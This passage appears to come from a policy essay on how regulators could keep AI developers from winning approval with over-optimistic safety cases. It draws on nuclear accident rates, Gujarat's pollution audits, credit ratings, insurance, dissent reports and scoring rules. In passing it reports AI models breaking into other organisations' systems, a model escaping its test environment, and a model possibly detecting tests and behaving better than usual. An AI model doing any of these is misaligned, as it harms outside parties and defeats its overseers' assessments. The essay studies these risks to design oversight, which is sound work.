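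Governments have been slow to apply the rule in full. The European Union is phasing it in, with a floor that rises from 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030, and some concessions last longer. The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk, but began redrafting the proposal after the banks strongly opposed it.

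### Nuclear accidents and reactor models

Nuclear power has detailed risk models and enough operating history to check them against. In 1975 a study for the US nuclear regulator estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 years combined, and five have had severe core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one meltdown in every 4,000 years of operation, five times the rate estimated in 1975.

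The rate depends on which accidents are counted and how. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and counting them as a single accident gives about 1 in 6,700. Also excluding Chernobyl, whose design was very different from that of Western reactors, gives 1 in 10,000. Including the partial meltdowns of the early decades would raise the rate above 1 in 4,000. People who want a particular answer can therefore find a reference class that supports it, just as they can find a model assumption that does. However, the choice of reference class changes the result by a factor of a few, while different assumptions in a risk model can change it by a factor of hundreds or more.

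The designers of some newer reactors put the risk of core damage below 1 in a million per year. Operating experience can't yet confirm this, because 95% confidence would require about three million reactor-years without an accident. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how much the new reactors could differ from the old ones. Suppose the claim is 1 in a million, with a typical error of a factor of ten, and the baseline is 1 in 4,000. If true risks in the class typically vary by a factor of about three, adjusting the claim toward the baseline gives about 1 in 12,000. If they vary by a factor of ten, the result is about 1 in 63,000. Designers can fairly argue for the wider variation by pointing to real improvements, such as cooling that works without electric pumps.

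### What could serve as a baseline for AI?

AI has no equivalent of nuclear power's 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and no catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. The rate of smaller AI incidents is one possible substitute, but it varies enormously with the situation. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems in about 1 in 47,000 of the test transcripts the company first searched. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, a model affected outsiders in about 1 run in 5.

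Those two rates could serve as baselines for narrow claims. A developer that says its agents will stay inside their test environment could be asked why its figure should be better than the relevant rate. Neither rate measures how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody knows what proportion of small incidents could turn into large ones, or whether a catastrophe would start in the same way. Somebody other than the developer would also need to count the incidents, because a developer that counted its own could report a lower rate by searching less.

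The other candidate for a baseline is how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong. This rate could serve as the chance that an argument is flawed, which is the missing number in Ord and colleagues' formula. The containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are examples of claims that turned out to be wrong, but nobody has counted the claims that held up, so the rate can't yet be calculated.

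A regulator could start to build an independent baseline by requiring every safety case to include predictions that an assessor can check within a year, such as how often users will bypass a safeguard. Suppose developers make 40 such predictions and five fail. A common way to estimate the failure rate from a small sample is to add one to the failures and two to the total, which gives 6 / 42, or about 14%. A developer with 20 predictions and no failures would still have an estimated failure rate of about 5%, so it could not use a short clean record to claim that its predictions never fail.

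The regulator would have to choose the predictions, since a developer could fill its safety case with ones that were certain to come true. Even then, the failure rate would probably understate how often claims about catastrophes are wrong, because those claims depend on longer arguments and rarer events, but it would still be better grounded than a developer's confidence in its own reasoning. The regulator could also use the records to estimate how large each developer's errors tend to be, which the shrinkage formula requires.

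### Systems without a precedent

The main objection to any baseline for frontier AI is that nothing similar enough has existed before. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any so far. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues argue that data from past projects can capture known risks but not those nobody has thought of.

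One reply is to use a broader class. No one has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest estimating its cost from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. For AI, a broad class might consist of ambitious new technologies whose makers called them safe before anyone had much experience with them. People also tend to overrate how unusual their own projects are, which Cantarelli and colleagues call uniqueness bias. An applicant has a further reason to see its project as unique if doing so lets it avoid an unflattering comparison.

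NASA's managers raised the same objection when they refused to compare the Space Shuttle with earlier, uncrewed rockets. Judged by the shuttle's eventual record, the crude baseline from those rockets overstated the risk by a factor of less than three, while the managers' figure understated it by a factor of about 1,500. NASA's working engineers came closest, so the inside view can be more accurate than a baseline when the people taking it know the system well and have no reason to bias their estimate.

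A baseline from a very broad class also constrains applicants less. If true risks in the class typically vary by three powers of ten around 1 in 1,000, and the regulator accepts that a claim of 1 in 100,000 has a typical error of one power of ten, the weight on the claim is 0.9 and the adjusted figure is about 1 in 63,000, so the developer keeps most of the benefit of its low figure. But if nothing like the system has existed before, the developer also has little to base its estimate on. If its typical error is also three powers of ten, the adjusted figure is 1 in 10,000, and the true risk still has roughly a one-in-six chance of being above 1 in 100.

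## Which other rules would stop the most optimistic case from winning?

The rule with the best evidence stops applicants from choosing their own assessors. Researchers in India combined it with three other changes to pollution audits and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Regulators could also change how they choose a winner, who pays when a safety claim proves wrong, or what a developer has to submit. None of these rules requires a good baseline, which helps with systems that have no precedent. But most of them work much better on claims that somebody can soon check than on a stated chance of catastrophe.

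### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, an audit firm can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

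Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently reporting measurements they had never taken.

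The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

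| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings repeated to check the auditor | None | 20% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Many of the false readings under the old system were just below the legal limit. A developer facing threshold approval would have the same incentive to understate its risk just enough to pass. The new system closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

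The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their emissions. An AI developer that could no longer count on a flattering assessment would likewise have more reason to make its system safer.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the parts to depend on each other. A factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody repeats them. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement.

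The new system mainly corrected strategic understatement. It could not have corrected an honest error that auditors and back-checkers shared, because both used the same equipment and procedures. Factories also knew the date of the auditor's visit and could still prepare for it. Similarly, an AI developer could give assessors a version of its model prepared for the assessment, or the model might detect the test and behave better than usual.

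Back-checks, like criticism from rivals, would work for refusal rates but not for a yearly chance of catastrophe. Paying assessors to agree with a second assessor about that chance would encourage them to give whatever answer is conventional in the field.

### Checkers that compete for customers

When the people being checked choose the checker, adding more checkers can make the checks worse. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate the risk of default, and for decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

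*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch gained a lot of business with industries where it gained less. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small share, companies with a low rating from Standard & Poor's were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high one. Where Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

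Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings rather than with defaults being harder to predict there. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its reason to protect it. Since defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, an agency can be lenient for a long time before investors notice.

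Car inspections in New York State provide evidence on a larger scale. Private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and a garage that passes a customer's car may also win years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor increased leniency, up to about the sixth. New garages were especially lenient, presumably because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with lower prices.

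Competition increased inspectors' leniency most for cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. For instance, an inspector could pass a dirty older car by secretly testing a clean one in its place. If AI assessors behaved the same way, they would be most lenient when judging how likely a catastrophe is, because those judgements are the hardest to check.

In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. AI assessors that specialised in, say, biology or cybersecurity might therefore have less reason to compete on leniency, but the developer could still pick the most lenient assessor within each specialty.

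### Private verifiers for AI

Several American proposals would create a market much like these. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes plans to license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would compete to certify AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

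Supporters mainly argue that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire experts more easily and update their methods faster. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Supporters could answer that the government would license the verifiers and hold them accountable. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and threatened to disqualify them, and 29% of their readings were still falsely reported as within the limit.

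California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have given developers another reason to seek a lenient verifier, because certification would have protected them from some lawsuits. In Connecticut, certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it.

A regulator could adopt most of the Gujarat system and still use the expertise of private verifiers. It could pay verifiers from a levy on developers, decide which verifier examines which developer and repeat some of the verifiers' tests. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator. But Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms for hundreds of factories, while there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to assess them. So a verifier would often know which developers it was likely to examine next, and its staff might hope to work for one of them. Random assignment could also send a verifier to a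 developer whose systems it didn't understand.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies without waiting for a law. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can no longer veto their reports, as it could earlier in the year, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

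This access should help with both honest errors and deliberate optimism. Someone who can read internal messages and test records can find out how many tests a developer ran and which results it left out. Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

Bank examiners are independent mainly because they work for a regulator the bank can't dismiss, which the comparison with AI assessors leaves out. AI assessors have access because a company agreed to give it to them. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access or ending the work.

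The November agreements suggest that their worst fear was unfounded, though OpenAI still negotiates the scope. The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute, including their denial that they leaked information to the press. Whoever was right, the arrangement is weak because an assessor that criticises a company too harshly could lose its access when the agreement comes up for renewal, much as Gujarat's auditors could lose a customer. If the law required this access and a regulator chose the assessors, harsh criticism would be less risky for them.

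### Choosing a middle estimate

Some governments avoid the winner's curse in public contracts by not choosing the lowest offer. Italian authorities used to award many public works contracts by discarding the most extreme offers and choosing the one closest to an average, so a contractor couldn't win by promising an impossibly low price.

Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, studied some Italian authorities that switched from the average rule to choosing the lowest offer. Winning prices fell, but later renegotiation cancelled out at least half of the savings. The average rule had therefore protected authorities against some unrealistic offers, but it had also given contractors little reason to offer a low price when they could afford one.

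For safety cases, choosing the middle estimate would remove the optimizer's curse but also most of the benefit of comparing systems. Suppose five developers' true risks vary by a standard deviation of one power of ten, and their honest estimates have errors of the same size. The system with the lowest estimate will on average be about 7 times safer than a typical one, but its stated risk will be about 7 times too low. The system with the middle estimate will have an accurate figure on average but be no safer than a typical one. Shrinking every estimate toward the baseline by the same weight and then picking the lowest would select the safer system and give an accurate figure, as long as the baseline was right.

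Developers would also stop reporting what they believed. Under an average rule, an applicant wins by guessing what its rivals will submit, so a developer with an unusually safe system would have to overstate its risk to have a chance of winning. The rule removes the reason to undercut rivals, but it also makes the estimates much less informative.

Groups of applicants can also manipulate the average. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) developed statistical tests to detect such groups and checked them against Italian auctions in which a court case had revealed the groups. Several firms would submit coordinated offers to move the average towards the offer they wanted to win. With only five AI developers, two or three could move the middle estimate a long way.

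European Union law has a milder rule for public contracts. If an offer looks abnormally low, the authority must ask the bidder to explain it, and may reject it if the explanation isn't good enough. An exceptionally efficient company can still win. An AI regulator could likewise demand an explanation for any risk estimate far below the others, which might expose both mistakes and deliberate optimism.

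The regulator would have to decide how far below the others an estimate must be to trigger the rule. If three systems are equally dangerous and honest estimates scatter by one power of ten, the lowest will typically be about 7 times below the middle one by chance. A strict trigger would therefore mostly catch honest developers, but they would only have to explain themselves. A dishonest developer that knew the trigger could keep its estimate just above it. The rule would also miss an error that made every developer's estimate too low.

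### Making the developer or its insurer pay

Developers would gain less from optimism if they had to pay for the damage when they were wrong. Some evidence for this comes from the oil industry, where small producers could avoid paying for pollution by going bankrupt. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower finds that after Texas began requiring them to post a bond or other financial security, production shifted towards larger companies and pollution problems fell sharply. This suggests that the companies with the least to lose had been taking the biggest risks.

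Liability discourages strategic understatement because it makes a false claim more expensive. It does less to prevent honest error, since a developer that believes its system is safe doesn't expect to pay. Compulsory insurance could help with both, which is why the AI Frontiers essay favors it over hired verifiers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, whether the developer lied or made a mistake, so it has a reason to inspect the system and to charge more or refuse cover if the safety case is weak.

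But insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too. If five insurers examine a developer and it buys the cheapest policy, it will tend to choose the insurer that most underestimates its risk. Car insurers can correct for this because they see thousands of claims a year. An insurer of AI catastrophes might see no claims for decades, and the first could bankrupt it.

The premium might not influence the developer much either. Suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover. If the insurer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of paying it all, a fair premium is $50 million. If the developer persuades the insurer that the chance is 1 in 10,000, the premium falls to $5 million. The $45 million saving is small compared with the $20 billion that approval was worth in the earlier example. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, which would make it a kind of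 assessor. A developer could then look for the most lenient insurer, or set up its own, as many large companies do for ordinary risks.

Even $50 billion would cover only a small part of a $3 trillion catastrophe. American nuclear law explicitly sets a similar limit. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion.

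The shared fund would also give each AI developer a financial reason to expose an optimistic rival, because developers would have to contribute to the cost of each other's accidents. A developer would even have some reason to reveal a flaw in a test they all used, though it would have to weigh this against the risk of losing its own approval.

Insurance and bonds would work better for smaller harms, such as a breach of another company's systems. Insurers could expect enough claims to learn from, and developers could afford to pay those claims. A regulator that used bonds would need to calculate their size properly, which Britain's Department for Transport failed to do for the West Coast rail franchise.

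### Dissent reports and vetoes

A regulator can also require somebody to argue against the safety case. OpenAI introduced a rule like this for itself in guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

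*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team has written its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, forms an independent view of the risk, and sets out both in a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and safety counts towards performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

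Giving every reviewer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Suppose a run is too dangerous by one standard deviation of the reviewers' errors, so each reviewer has a 16% chance of wrongly finding it acceptable. If three reviewers judge it independently, there is about a 0.4% chance that none of them vetoes it. Vetoes also block more of the runs that are acceptable. If a run is safe enough by the same margin, a single reviewer would approve it 84% of the time, but all three would do so only 60% of the time.

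The reviewers' errors wouldn't really be independent, because they would all read the same safety case, work for the same company and share its interest in continuing. Vetoes therefore protect much better against one executive's honest misjudgement than against a company that wants to be optimistic. They are still a stronger check than the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework, under which company leadership could reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

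A dissent report can expose both kinds of optimism, but its value depends heavily on who writes it. Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people told to play devil's advocate did less to improve a group's thinking than people who really disagreed. A company could also give the job to someone unlikely to cause trouble, or let the dissenter know that a harsh report would damage their career. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates suggests paying the dissenter for serious flaws that a third party confirms.

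Recent events at OpenAI show why the dissenter needs protection. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Neither employee had a veto. Under the new guidelines, the training team would at least have to answer a dissenter's objections, and the objections would reach people who could stop the run.

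A company can also reorganise its internal reviewers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blames the company's culture, not a missing rule, and thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, reviewers in the same culture would probably be slow to use a veto.

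Outside reviewers can write a full counter-case, an argument that the system is dangerous. The external review of DeepMind's safety case came close to this and took each reviewer roughly three weeks. A regulator could fit a similar review into the 30 days the American framework allows if the reviewers had all the documents on the first day. A developer could defeat the review by sending documents late or limiting what the reviewers could see.

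### Scoring developers' forecasts

A regulator that asks developers for predictions it can check within a year can also make honesty their best strategy. It charges each developer a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a developer believes the chance is q but states p, its expected penalty is:

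q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The developer can't change the last term by altering its forecast, so it minimises its expected penalty by stating what it believes. Suppose the regulator multiplies the result by $1 billion. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that users will bypass a safeguard within a year, but states 5%. The understatement adds 0.15² × $1 billion, or $22.5 million, to its expected penalty. The penalty could deter strategic understatement if stating the lower figure was worth less than that to the developer. It could also reduce honest error by giving the developer regular feedback and a reason to pay attention to it.

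The incentive to report risk honestly almost disappears for catastrophes. If a developer believes the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 but states 1 in 100,000, the same formula adds about $8 to its expected penalty. Another common rule bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability the developer gave to what happened. Scaled the same way, this rule would add about $140,000, still far too little to matter when approval is worth billions.

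Developers could also game the scores, so somebody else would have to record the outcomes, as with incident counts. The regulator also should not give a prize to the developer with the best score. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who compete to come first do better by exaggerating, because an extreme forecast that happens to be right can beat many sensible ones. A contest for the most accurate safety case would therefore bring back part of the problem that scoring was meant to solve.

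### Approval that can be withdrawn

Optimism is less profitable if the regulator can withdraw approval later. Suppose approval is worth $2 billion a year for ten years, and the regulator discovers after one year that the safety case was wrong. If it withdraws approval at once, the developer gains $2 billion from its optimism instead of $20 billion. Withdrawal works against honest mistakes as well as deliberate understatement of risk, because the regulator needs to show only that the safety case was wrong.

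OpenAI's guidelines contain a version of this rule for training. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, the company is supposed to pause every run that depends on that safety case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This default is useful because inaction stops the run, but staff could get around it by acknowledging alerts without investigating them.

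Developers do sometimes pause training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. But OpenAI was responding to a serious and public failure, so the pause is little evidence of whether it would do the same over an ambiguous warning.

Regulators can be slow to withdraw an approval even when there is good evidence against it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the company ran another trial. The results came out in 2019 and showed no benefit, but the company resisted, and the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until April 2023. An AI developer would have similar reasons to delay, and if it had published the model's parameters, nobody could withdraw the model.

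If approvals expired every year unless the regulator renewed them, delay would hurt the developer. At each renewal, the regulator could compare the developer's predictions with what had happened and ask a new assessor to examine the case. A developer might try to escape a bad record by applying again with a new model, so the regulator would need to keep a record for each company as well as each model.
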